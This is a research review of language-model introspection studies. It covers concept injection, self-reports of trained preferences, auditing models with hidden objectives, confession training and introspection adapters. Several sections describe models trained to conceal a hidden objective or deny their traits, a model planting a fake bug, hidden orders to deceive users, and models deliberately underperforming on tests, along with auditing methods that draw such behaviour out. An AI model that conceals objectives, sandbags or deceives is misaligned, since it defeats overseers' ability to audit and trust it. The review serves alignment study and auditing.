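| Document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

The values of d′ and c are only illustrative. The percentages are probabilities averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each pattern, not counts of separate decisions. The 39.9 percent average may include some concepts near 100 percent and others near zero.

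Even so, the document seems to have let more of the evidence affect the model's answers, rather than only loosening its criterion. If sensitivity had been 2.15 all along, a model strict enough to give 0.2 percent false alarms should still have said "yes" to about 23 percent of the injections. A fixed leaning towards "no" would also lower the odds of "yes" by the same factor with and without an injection, leaving their ratio unchanged. But the injection multiplied the odds by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it.

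That evidence existed inside the model under either prompt. The researchers injected the concept into layers 21 to 42 of 64 and applied the model's final word-scoring step to each layer. The "yes" signal appeared around layer 48 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, then dropped near the output. At the peak, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent.

They suggest three reasons for the drop, none of which they tested. Post-training may have penalized claims to unusual abilities. The pretraining text may contain few examples of AI systems truthfully making such claims. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

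Other results make the document's effect harder to determine. The best of the 24 prompts asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient," after meaningless filler text as long as the document, and did not describe the injection. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 84 percent, compared with 70 percent for the prompt that combined the document with an accurate description. The model also reached 84 percent when the prompt combined the document with the false claim that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently could not tell what they had done to it.

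In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the document had the opposite effect. Accuracy was 75.2 percent without it and 37.9 percent with it. Since guessing gives 50 percent, the probability of "yes" with the document must have been about 24 points higher when there was no injection than when there was one. The two models don't fit a single account of how information about introspection helps a model introspect.

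Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to pick the planted concept from a numbered list and read its choice near the last layer. When the correct answer was "programming," Qwen picked it 99.9 percent of the time, and when it was "death," 89 percent, but it never picked "cats" or "bread." The numbered lists were freshly shuffled, so an impulse to say a particular word can't explain these results. But the planted concept may have persisted and influenced the choice without the model detecting that it had been planted. The researchers acknowledge this, and they found that identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance.

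### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

An injection might make a model say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and "yes" did not become more common. The results for open models are less clear. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes part of the apparent detection to a general shift towards "yes," although models still did better than chance on a harder version with ten sentences to choose from. In Pearson-Vogel's study, injections left answers to simple factual questions almost unchanged but shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

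*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a good argument that a push towards "yes" can't fully explain the model's detections. If adding a pattern pushes the model towards "yes," adding its exact opposite should push it away. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often, the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts in each direction. In 23.3 percent of pairs, both directions led to a detection.

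Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel raise a deeper objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of the two a model detected. The three researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but they didn't alter its activations.

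Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result when they could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. But they also often reported an injected thought when the prompt alone had pushed them towards the concept. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that a thought had been injected, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-way test.

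Singh and colleagues therefore think the models may only be detecting that something is irregular. They require introspection in the strong sense to involve a representation that is about another representation. They compare a model that only detects irregularity to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large. Such a program would detect injections reliably without monitoring its own state in any interesting sense.

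How damaging this is depends on what the self-report is for. A person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from, and Singh and colleagues say that identifying the source is neither necessary nor sufficient for the strong kind of introspection. An auditor might be content with a model that reliably said "something is pushing me towards this topic." But these models also blamed their activations when the cause was a sentence in plain view, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students blamed a teacher's accent for a dislike that his coldness had caused. The models may still have detected a real influence even when they were guessing at its cause.

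Some attempts to reproduce the effect found nothing. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a search over layers and injection strengths that produced no answer meeting Lindsey's standard. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that an injection in the same model raised "yes" relative to "no" in the intermediate layers, but the late layers suppressed this shift, so a search through written answers would miss it. *Introspection or entropy?* compares the shift towards "yes" on the injection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

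Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent success. He also examined how accurate answers relate to denials based on a model's identity as an AI. This matters because a model that has learned that AI systems have no mental states may deny having an injected thought regardless of what is in its activations.

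Only developers can inject concepts into closed models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different. That seems fair, although explaining the behavior of open models without introspection does not show that Claude's behavior has the same explanation. Lindsey's control questions, for example, gave a cleaner result in Claude than similar questions did in Qwen.

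### Where a report gets blocked

A model can answer "yes" for many reasons, so a test that requires a more specific answer is more informative. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a prompt with ten labeled words. Without changing the text, they injected a concept at one of the words or at none of them, then asked the model for the label of the affected word, or "none" if no word was affected. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. The table shows averages over six ways of labeling the words.

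| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time, and a general push towards "yes" can't identify the right word. Neither random patterns of the same strength nor replacing a word in the prompt with the concept's name helped the models find the word. But the researchers tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the researchers put the digit labels in random order, Llama reported an injection on most trials that had none, correctly answering "none" only 13 percent of the time.

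The study's main contribution is to separate two steps in producing the report. Attention heads are model components that carry information between positions in the text. In each model, one or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, helped select which word to name. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, the gate heads, influenced whether the model named a word at all. When the researchers gave the router heads values from an injection at one word and the gate heads values from an injection at another, the model usually named the word that matched the router heads' values. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none," even though the router heads still supplied a location.

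So a model can contain the information needed for a correct report and still deny that anything happened. The researchers forced that state by resetting the heads, and it remains unclear whether ordinary wrong answers of "none" arise in the same way. Zou and colleagues also disagree with Singh's team about what the result means. They consider detecting an unusual internal change a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through the model's own text and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

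*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability to detect changes to their own computation in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model questions from standard benchmarks, altered one component while the model processed them, and asked whether its computation had changed. As a control, he also asked after runs in which he had altered nothing.

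Ferrara scored the models by AUROC, the chance that the evidence for "yes" is stronger on a randomly chosen altered run than on a sham run. Guessing would score 0.5, and over 11,216 pairs of runs the models scored about 0.5007. Ferrara found no significant difference, and he also used a test that bounds the size of the effect, which put it below 0.15 percentage points. This avoids the error Shanks criticized, which is treating a weak test's failure to detect awareness as proof that awareness is absent.

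To check that his method could detect success, Ferrara also tested a model he had trained to report such changes. It was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest possible with 100 trials of each kind under a common correction for perfect scores.

A simple classifier that read the activations of two of the untrained models told altered runs from sham runs with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. At the last layer before the answer, it made no errors on new cases. Ferrara concludes that the information is present and that the path from internal state to verbal report fails. This is probably right about the path, but the classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems of what the models know. Each layer adds its results to the numbers it receives, so a pattern added early can survive to the end, where a classifier trained to look for it will find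 it, even if nothing in the model ever uses it.

One model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question on every trial that could be scored, but it was less confident when Ferrara had altered its computation. Its confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Under the standard model, this is a d′ of about 0.53, compared with zero for its answers. The result is similar to using bets to look for awareness in someone who always answers "no." But it is weaker evidence of awareness than it would be in a person, because damage to a computation could make any answer less certain without the model detecting the damage.

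The two studies used models of similar size but reached opposite results, perhaps because their methods differed. Zou's team looked for the conditions under which reporting works best. Ferrara tested many components, depths and kinds of question, and there was no particular reason to expect most of his alterations to be noticeable. Together, the studies suggest that small open models can report some strong, well-chosen injections but not most other changes.

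### Why a model says no

Some of the denials reflect a lack of access. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection of "trees" 97 percent of the time and an injection of "monuments" never, although the question and the model's general caution were the same. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to two sets of features, or activation patterns. "Gate" features promote "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. (They are distinct from Zou's gate heads, though they play a similar role.) Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers each respond weakly to some kinds of injection. Together they reduce the gates' activity, but they reduce it less for concepts that Gemma tends to miss. The evidence for those concepts is too weak where the decision takes place, and making the model more willing to report injections would not strengthen it.

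Other denials reflect a strict criterion for reporting an injection. Removing the pattern that drives refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent. The new rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. A model with that sensitivity and a criterion strict enough to detect only 10.8 percent of injections would raise a false alarm about once in 850 control trials. At that rate, Gemma's original record of no false alarms would be unsurprising unless there were several thousand control trials. The whole improvement could therefore come from a looser criterion, with no gain in the model's ability to tell injection trials from control trials.

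This strictness comes at least partly from training. Post-training produces the refusal pattern and, for the most part, the gates. But the gates still work after the refusal pattern is removed, so more than one mechanism leads the model to answer "no." The gates also don't seem to require training specifically on denying inner states. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, reliable detection appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on any single subject area produced some of this effect, which also persisted when any one area was left out.

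Gemma's high criterion and its trained habit are the same thing, since training set the criterion. Qwen's default "no" is harder to classify. The signal reached the late layers, which counts against a complete lack of access, but the odds suggest that something besides a fixed leaning towards "no" kept it out of the answer. The last layers appear to discard much of the evidence under some wordings and pass it on under others. A "no" from such a model is weak evidence that it lacks the information, and rephrasing the question is a better check than repeating it.

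Gemma's default "no" hides some real detections, but it also makes a "yes" informative. Before post-training, a "yes" from Gemma gave no information about whether a concept had been planted.

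## Models trained to have a hidden trait, and models trained to report one

Auditors usually care more about the lasting habits a model acquires in training than about a concept injected a moment ago. Researchers can create such habits deliberately by training model organisms, so here too they know whether a self-report is right.

For a fair test, the training text must not describe the trait, or the model could simply repeat the description. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models only on examples of behavior, such as risky or cautious choices, and then asked them to describe themselves. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could say with significant accuracy whether they had become risk-seeking or risk-averse. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability real but unreliable. It may also not involve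 looking inward. Training a model to take risks might separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker, and the description would then be true without depending on the habit.

### Reporting weights learned from examples

Plunkett and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini something more precise to report than "risk-seeking". The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, multiplied it by the attribute's value, added up the results and had the character choose the option with the higher total. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't use common sense to guess whether a character preferred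 high or low ceilings.

The researchers then took a new set of choices and estimated from it the weights the models actually used. They asked the models to report these weights in separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlations.

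| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and the random weights behind the examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported and used for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

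The original models had not learned the preferences and could hardly guess them, so the trained models' reports must reflect something they had learned. After the trained models were also taught to report their preferences, they did so nearly as well as the people choosing homes in Morris's study.

The last two rows show results from tests of whether the skill carries over to preferences that nobody planted. The models had to decide, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, and their reports about such choices improved as much as the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that uses common sense to pick the cereal can also use it to guess the weights, and training may mainly have taught it how to use a scale from −100 to 100. Plunkett and colleagues don't report a comparison with outside observers, like the one in Morris's study, that could rule this out. They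 also say they tested only choices between options with listed attributes, so it is not known whether a model trained this way would report an influence that was not on the list.

### Models trained to deny

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The model had learned that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, have biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It tailored its answers to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*.

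Other researchers later rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy and colleagues asked the rebuilt version 100 general questions about its behavior, and its answers disclosed only 2 of its 52 biases. Anthropic's original model seems to have represented the objective in a form it could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer even a question like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. This looks like withholding, although the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the objective could easily have missed them in a list that also included "assistant," "bot" and other ordinary words.

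The *AuditBench* collection contains 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviors. Some subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The models often confessed when asked directly, but rarely did after the researchers trained them not to. The later denials are therefore unlikely to come from a simple lack of access to information about the behavior, at least in models that learned it from demonstrations. Other models learned it from documents describing the behavior, so their early confessions may only have repeated the documents.

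An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behavior. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
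| Writing the start of the model's answers, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Confessions account for little of even the 35.5 percent. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies, so the agent could notice them whatever the model said about itself. The agent rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic researchers by chatting. But when it had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The models had learned to guard their statements about themselves, but these user messages were not about them. The agent followed up by posing as people from different companies, and it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

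Pushing models towards honesty did worse than plain chat because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. The push seems to have lowered their threshold for confessing without making the confessions more informative.

Which tools work best also depends on how the models acquired their behaviors. For models trained on documents, having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80 percent of investigations. For the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the more effective training against disclosure, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A trait that develops by accident in ordinary training may be even harder to find, since nobody wrote documents about it.

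### Rewarding a model for confessing

If a model withholds information because disclosure lowers its reward, changing the reward should help. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the answer.

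In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations that went unconfessed would then be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half the cases, or 22 percent if it did so in a fifth of them.

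The tests differed from the training data and included hallucination and scheming, so confessing seems to carry over to new kinds of misbehavior. But anyone could find many of the violations by checking the answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted this in its confession.

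According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not recognized. So the training seems to make the model less likely to withhold what it knows, but does much less to help it report influences it can't detect. Suppose a bank told the loan model to ignore religion. The model might honestly report that it had complied, because its reasoning mentioned only debt, even if religion had affected its decision.

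OpenAI tested whether a model would learn to write confessions that score well regardless of whether they are true. It trained both the answers and the confessions with a weak scorer that was easy to fool. The answers increasingly exploited the scorer's weaknesses, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually admitting nearly every violation. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that the scorer will accept. That explanation is plausible for a miscounted sentence but much less so for the cause of a loan decision, since "the debt was too high" takes no effort to invent and a scorer that sees only the transcript cannot refute it.

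### Training on influences that researchers have measured

Researchers can avoid relying on a scorer's impression by measuring an influence first and training the model on the result. Li, Guo and colleagues did this for Qwen3 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. Before this training, the model answered yes only 8.6 percent of the time when asked whether removing the hint would change its answer.

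After training on measured examples, the model correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint, including the new answer, 83.4 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, did so 58.1 percent of the time. The models in *Looking Inward* had no such advantage when predicting whether a hint would sway them.

This result may come from similarity between models more than from privileged access. In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama 3.1's 76.2, while Qwen scored 70.3. A model very similar to Qwen might do equally well on the hints, but the study didn't include one. The trained model was also describing a frozen copy of itself from before training, and training had changed its own behavior. The hints all had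 one format, so the result provides little evidence about a subtler influence such as an applicant's religion. The researchers warn that important explanations still need to be checked by experiment.

Shenoy and colleagues tried to get models to report a much wider range of habits. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home or adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that attaching it to any of these versions would make the model describe its habit. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a version whose habits are unknown and ask about them.

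The adapter carried over surprisingly well to the *AuditBench* models, which it had not been trained on. The investigating agent succeeded 59 percent of the time with it. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0 percent for its own best one, so the lead may be only about a point. The rebuilt model with the hidden objective reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter, up from 2. But it never reported the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

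The adapter also produces many false reports, often making the original Llama, which has no planted habit, describe habits from the adapter's own training. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models from an earlier auditing game that had been trained to underperform deliberately on tests. Ten other methods had failed to detect this trait reliably. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of the two models' answers described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent for models without the trait. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.56. That's useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a single answer is weak evidence that a model has the trait.

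The adapter is worse at getting a model to report habits the model already had when the adapter's training began, which are often the kind an auditor would be looking for. In two tests, 22 and 26 percent of reports were correct when researchers added the habit afterwards, but only 8 and 10 percent were when the habit was already there.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability that models already have. In Qwen3 14B, adding one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, and so small a change seems unlikely to have taught the model self-knowledge from nothing. The change may also have loosened the model's criterion for reporting a trait, and a rise in correct descriptions alone can't rule that out. Users talk to the model without the adapter, so accurate reports with it attached don't make the model's ordinary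 reports about itself more reliable.

### Reporting a state that nobody can see in the text

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, published in October 2026, Jonas Geiping trained models to report definite facts about their own processing. The paper compares this skill to a person's sense of where their limbs are. The models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat." One model had 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would almost never be right.

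Training changes the router too, so a correct answer recorded at the start may be wrong an hour later. A model that learned from such outdated answers could improve only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore read each answer from the same run of the network he was using for training. He also gave less weight to cases where a table of the most common answer for each word would have given the right answer.

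The models learned to answer most kinds of questions, but not questions about what share of the router's weight the top expert received. The skill carried over to longer conversations and to questions about how the router had handled an earlier answer about routing. When Geiping forced the router to choose differently, the accuracy of the models' reports usually stayed above chance, but the reports failed when he replaced the top expert with a random one.

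His own definition requires a report to change when the internal state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same. Near-ties between two experts test this, because tiny rounding differences can change which one the router picks for identical text. The models named one of the two experts, but were no better than chance at naming the one the router had picked. So their reports probably depend partly on the router's actual choice and partly on its usual choice for such a text.

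In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, training models to report an internal state left their results on tests of honesty, truthfulness and faithfulness broadly unchanged. Learning to report one internal state accurately apparently does little to improve reports about others. For example, a model that can name the expert in layer 17 may still give the wrong reason for rejecting a loan.

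### Does the report depend on what drives the decision?

In a second study from October 2026, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for the link between report and behavior inside the network. They repeated the experiment with Macbeth's condo on open models, training them only on choices. Accurate reporting appeared late in training. After 1,000 steps, Qwen3 32B's choices already matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Two smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

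Where a model stores its learned preferences seems to affect how accurately it reports them. In the 32B model, the preferences had moved to earlier layers by the time its reports became accurate. Qwen3 14B reported poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suspect that a preference stored too late in the network comes after the layers that could report it. If so, training can give a model a habit that it follows consistently but cannot describe, even if nobody intended to hide it.

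The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. One model in each pair started from the step-1,000 version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the step-3,000 version and reported accurately. For every part of the newly trained weights, they estimated how much it contributed to the decision and how much to the report, which gave two lists of numbers, a and b. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

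similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect. This is good causal evidence that their decisions and reports rely on some of the same parts.

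The measure isn't yet accurate enough to judge an individual model. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a cutoff of 0.28 would wrongly accept about 2 percent of the inaccurate reporters and reject about 40 percent of the accurate ones. The measure might also reflect some other difference between the step 1,000 and step 3,000 versions of Qwen, since all the accurate models were built on one and all the inaccurate models on the other.

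Some of the models that reported accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator," whose reports are true but come from a separate mechanism from the one behind its decisions. It would pass any accuracy test until something changed its decisions without changing its reports.

### Changing behavior by training what a model would say

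Training a model's reports can also change the behavior they describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, in which Anthropic researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of thousands of tasks and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. They trained it to respond with a short reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

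Afterwards, Claude behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. In one test, it had to summarize the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to bring in more fees. Its score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

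Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the J-space while Claude was reading the tasks. Removing the patterns for 176 such words raised the trained model's score on the first test from 0.07 back to 0.22 and had no effect on the original model, so those patterns account for most of the improvement. On the second test, removing 63 patterns made both models more deceptive, raising the scores to 0.48 for the original and 0.23 for the trained model. This leaves about three-quarters of the difference between them unexplained.

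An auditor can therefore find that a model's report and behavior agree because the behavior changed to match the report. That is good if the report describes what everyone wants the model to do. But the reflections Claude learned to write came from a list of principles, and nobody had checked them against the causes of its earlier behavior. A model trained this way may give a principled reflection whether or not principles influenced what it just did.

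### Accurate reports or convincing ones

Developers can reward a model for accurate reports only when they can check them, but they most need reports about influences they can't check. Training may strengthen the link between an influence and the report, and this improvement would carry over to influences nobody has measured. It may instead teach the model what accurate reports sound like. Either result would raise the model's score on the cases developers can check, but the second would make its remaining errors harder to spot.

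Suppose a bank measured the effect of religion on thousands of the loan model's decisions and trained the model to report it. The model might learn to detect the influence, or it might learn to say "religion may have affected this decision" whenever an application mentions a religion. To find out which, the bank could train away the bias without retraining the reports, then ask the model again. If the model still cited religion after the bias was gone, its new explanation would be no better connected to its decisions than the old one about debt. The trained models in *Looking Inward* passed a similar test, but it involved predicting their answers rather than explaining them.

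## How far the comparison with patients holds

Researchers often borrow clinical terms such as confabulation, blindsight and anosognosia for the gaps in models' self-reports. Sometimes a patient and a model only behave alike, sometimes their reports also go wrong for a similar reason, and sometimes the two conditions share little more than a name. A similar mechanism would be the most useful match, because it would help predict how a model will do on new tests.

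| Clinical pattern | Closest finding in a model | Where the match lies |
|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Claude breaks lines in the right place with no count in its J-space | Behavior, partly mechanism |
| Split brain | Models give reasons for an option that a program picked at random | Behavior, roughly mechanism |
| Amnesia | A model explains its answer after software has deleted its reasoning | Mechanism, in outline |
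| Anosognosia | Models with degraded weights fail to report it | Mostly the name |

### The four patterns

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares Claude's line breaks to blindsight, because in both cases information guides behavior without reaching the part of the system that produces reports. But unlike a blindsight patient, who still says he sees nothing when asked, Claude gave the right line length as soon as it was asked. In this respect Claude is more like a driver who changes gear without thinking but can say which gear the car is in. The Spanish passage is a closer match, since Claude wrote in one language and named another, though only after researchers had altered its activations. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention a similar split in healthy people, in whom a visual illusion can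 distort reports without necessarily affecting hand movements.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere received the instruction "walk." The patient got up, and his explanation, which came from the left hemisphere that controls speech, was that he wanted a drink. Šekrst calls reasoning traces that leave out a decisive hint structurally analogous to this. The behavior is similar, but surgery had cut the patient's speaking hemisphere off from the instruction, while a hint normally stays in the text that the model reads as it explains itself. The models that named a "secret" option are a better match, because their choice was caused by a random pick outside the network, which they had no access to. Two other papers make the comparison more cautiously, which seems right for the hint experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Is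 Not Explainability* (2026) offers the split-brain studies only as a cautionary analogy and warns against treating models as human, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) says only that models "may exhibit a structural analog of confabulation."

The split-brain comparison also applies to some of the tools researchers use to read models. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines what could justify treating such a description as knowledge of the other model's processes, when it comes from interpretation rather than direct access. The describing model is first trained on a third model's summaries of what the model being described would be thinking. An auditor who distrusts a model's self-report and relies on such a description instead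 may therefore be replacing one interpreter with another.

Amnesia resembles what happens when chat software deletes a model's reasoning before the next question. But the word list leaves some effect in an amnesic patient's brain, whereas a model's weights don't change during a conversation. If the software deleted the model's answer too, the model would show no priming. Training may be a better parallel, because it changes the weights. Some amnesic patients learned to program a computer with little memory of the lessons, and a model can pick up a habit from thousands of examples but may not be able to say where the habit came from.

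The match is weakest for anosognosia. A model that has learned through rewards to deny inner states says "no," as the patients do, but the patients did not learn their denials that way. To look for a closer match, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, gave four open models a known impairment by quantizing them, which means storing their weights less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. They then asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had, using 240 variants of the questions.

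The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit ones. Only some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, and the results varied widely with the quantization method. Yet a simple classifier could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly from their activations just after the first quantized layer.

Watching a video of themselves can help patients with anosognosia recognize their paralysis, so Izawa and colleagues also showed the models their own writing. This brought no consistent improvement. The result is limited evidence that the models differ from the patients, because a video plainly shows that an arm isn't moving, while the models' writing contained almost no sign of which version had produced it. A classifier identified the version just under 40 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

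The intact 16-bit models couldn't reliably report their own precision either, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. A healthy person notices a paralyzed arm, so something must have gone wrong in a patient who doesn't. Izawa and colleagues say that the patients' monitoring is damaged, whereas models probably never developed any. After training, their models identified their precision perfectly under the quantization method used in training, but failed with other methods.

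*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) suggests a different clinical term, anosodiaphoria, for models that record a defect in the work they are checking and then approve the work as sound. Neurologists use the term for patients who acknowledge a disability but seem indifferent to it. It describes the behavior well, and the paper doesn't claim that models have brain lesions or feelings. But the defect is in the work, not in the model, so the behavior looks more like poor judgment than poor self-knowledge.

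### A small part that can report

The best argument for the comparison applies to undamaged brains too. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that specialized systems do most of the brain's work in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all those systems can use it, including the ones that produce speech. Dehaene and Naccache see the J-space as an analog of this workspace, because it is small, many parts of the network draw on it, and Claude needs it more for flexible reasoning than for routine tasks. It emerged in training without anyone designing it, so they suggest that brains and models may have arrived at the same solution to the same problem.

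If the parallels hold, gaps between behavior and report are normal in both people and models, because much of what shapes behavior never enters the part that can report. Healthy people would then be a better comparison for models than patients are. But one of the parallels, the reportability of the J-space, is weak evidence because the lens was built to find reportable contents.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed giving Claude the tests researchers use for awareness in people, and Anthropic tried several of them while the two were still writing. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends to trigger either a strong, widespread brain response or a weak one that soon fades. Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving a model increasingly strong stimuli to see whether the J-space switches on as abruptly. In a related analysis with ambiguous evidence, Claude's early layers represented the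 ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on one reading.

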